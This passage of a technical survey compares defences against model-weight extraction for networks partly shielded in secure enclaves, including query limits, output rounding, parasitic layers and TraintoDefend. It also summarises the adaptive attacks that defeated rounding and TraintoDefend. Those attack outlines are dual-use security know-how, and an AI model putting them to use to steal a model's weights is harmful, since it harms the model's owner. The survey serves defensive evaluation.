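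TEESlice had 6 to 47 times the throughput of a fully shielded model, and 8% to 71% of the throughput of an unprotected one. The designer has to train the secret blocks for this arrangement. Each mask is safe to use only once and needs a precomputed correction, so the system needs a steady supply of both.

### Limiting the number of queries

A query limit works only if the device's owner can't reset the count. An enclave's working memory disappears when it restarts, so it has to save the count somewhere else. If it writes the count to ordinary storage, even encrypted, the owner can copy the file, use up the queries and put the old file back. The enclave will accept the old file because it is genuine. To prevent this, a designer needs a hardware counter that only goes up or a server that keeps the count, though a server rules out offline use. If updating the counter is slow, the enclave can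 reserve 1,000 queries at a time and lose any unused ones when it restarts.

Whether a query limit can stop exact recovery without disturbing honest users depends on how often they use the model. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, ran complete weight-recovery attacks on networks with 784 inputs. The attacks took about 655,000 queries on average for two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 10 to 12 million for two layers of 128. A phone that recognises its owner's face 100 times a day would take 18 years to make 655,000 queries, so a limit well below that would not affect its owner. A security camera that classifies one image per second would make that many in eight days.

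Trained copies need far fewer queries. The phone would take ten days to make the 1,000 queries that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used for their copy based on a public network. An attacker can also get ten times the limit by buying ten devices with the same model. Online services already have this problem. Khilar cites a report by the AI company Anthropic about an attempt to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

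### Rounding or withholding the output

If later layers run outside the enclave, the enclave has to return a tensor, but it can round the entries first. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding class probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but the attack still did much better than one that used only labels. Weight recovery depends on much smaller differences. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack.

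Later attackers adapted. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a course project at MIT, rounded the outputs of small ReLU networks to multiples of 2^(1−N). The 2020 attack succeeded on eight of nine networks at N = 64 and on none at N = 32, although rounding at N = 32 changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The students then wrote an attack that measures slopes over much longer steps, so that the output changes by many rounding units. On six networks with one hidden layer, it succeeded as follows:

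| N | Size of a rounding step | Networks copied |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10^−10 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−6 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10^−6 | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10^−5 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 8 × 10^−3 | 0 of 6 |

The attack fails at coarse settings because a step long enough to change the output by several units usually makes another neuron switch. Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding at N = 8 is safe, but on the only network with two hidden layers that they tried, the attack still produced a copy with an average error of about 11% at that setting. They counted any copy with an error below 50% as a success, so many of the copies they counted may be far from exact.

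Rounding makes a query limit more effective because the attacker needs more queries. For a network with about 3,300 parameters, the new attack used 7.7 million queries at N = 32 and 12.2 million at N = 18. Random noise has a similar effect, since the attacker has to repeat queries to average it out. Averaging 100 replies to the same query reduces independent noise by a factor of ten. Neither rounding nor noise does much to stop an attacker from training a copy on natural activations, because training doesn't depend on tiny differences between outputs. Moderate rounding probably does little harm to honest users, because the networks that Shao and colleagues tested tolerated small errors in hidden blocks well.

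Returning only a label withholds much more, but every later layer then has to fit inside the enclave. Honest users of many products would lose nothing, since all 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues examined gave users only the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues treat a fully shielded model that returns only labels as the best protection any split can offer. But an attacker can still train a copy on the labels, and newer weight-recovery attacks on small networks also need only labels.

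### Changing the network itself

Some defences try to make the weights harder to work out, rather than changing the queries or replies. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, inserted small "parasitic" networks between a model's layers. Each one passes its input on almost unchanged, but its ReLUs create extra kinks that an attacker has to tell apart from the original ones. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, most versions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, though one reduced it from 99.11% to 96.64%.

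Chabanne and colleagues tested images altered to fool the original network and found that 12–43% of them no longer fooled the protected version. This shows that the boundaries between classes had moved, but it gives little indication of how many queries a copy would take. They never ran an extraction attack on the protected networks. Each parasitic network has only about 300 weights, so it hardly increases the number of unknowns. The attacker doesn't have to remove it either, because a copy that includes it works just as well.

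Kurian and Aysu's defence, TraintoDefend, changes how the owner trains the model. They add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights),

where the sum covers neurons in the same layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They reasoned that neurons with similar weights would switch on and off together, so an attacker who measured a change in slope would get a mixture of several neurons' weights. The trained network runs exactly as fast as before, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Existing attacks had copied the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but failed on the protected ones after 48 hours. Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that their defence doesn't improve theoretical security.

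In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* showed that the attacks had failed for a different reason. The researchers made about 1.6 million small test steps around critical points in six protected networks. At the three smallest step sizes, no step made two first-layer neurons switch together, so the attacker's measurements were still clean, but the software grouped them wrongly. It needed only about ten of the 784 weight ratios to agree before it attributed two measurements to the same neuron. In the protected networks, different neurons often passed this test, and the software merged all the neurons in the layer into one group.

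The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares all the available weights and the bias. This raised the recovery rate for first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors below one part in a million. They didn't copy the later layers. However, Kurian and Aysu had argued that protecting the first layer was enough because an attacker needs it to reach the others, and a defender can no longer rely on that argument. Making neurons exactly identical wouldn't help either, since a copy can replace identical neurons with a single one.

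Output rounding and TraintoDefend both looked effective until someone designed attacks specifically against them. A designer who wants to rely on such a defence should therefore test it against attackers who know how it works and can adapt. The tests of TraintoDefend are directly relevant to a shielded segment, because the attacker could freely set every input to the protected layer, as boundary choice allows.

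### Comparing the defences

Only verification and masking lower an attacker's level of access. The other measures still let the attacker choose the activations at the boundary, but restrict how the attacker can use that choice.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | Cost to the designer | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and range checks | Tensors outside fixed limits | Almost none | Occasional refusals if the limits are tight |
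| Distribution checks | Tensors far from natural ones | Memory for reference data | Refusals of unusual but real inputs |
| Verified earlier layers | Boundary choice | Slower inference and extra secure memory | Small loss of accuracy |
| Verification with masking, as in TEESlice | Boundary choice and observation | Special training and a supply of masks | Little change in accuracy, slower replies |
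| Query limit | Queries beyond the limit | A counter that the owner can't reset | Heavy users may run out |
| Rounded output | Fine detail in each reply | Almost none | Small errors |
| Label-only output | The output tensor and scores | All later layers must run inside the enclave | No confidence scores |
| Parasitic layers | No demonstrated loss | Extra computation | Usually a small change in accuracy |
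| TraintoDefend | Very little, once the attack adapts | A changed training objective | Accuracy changes by less than one point |
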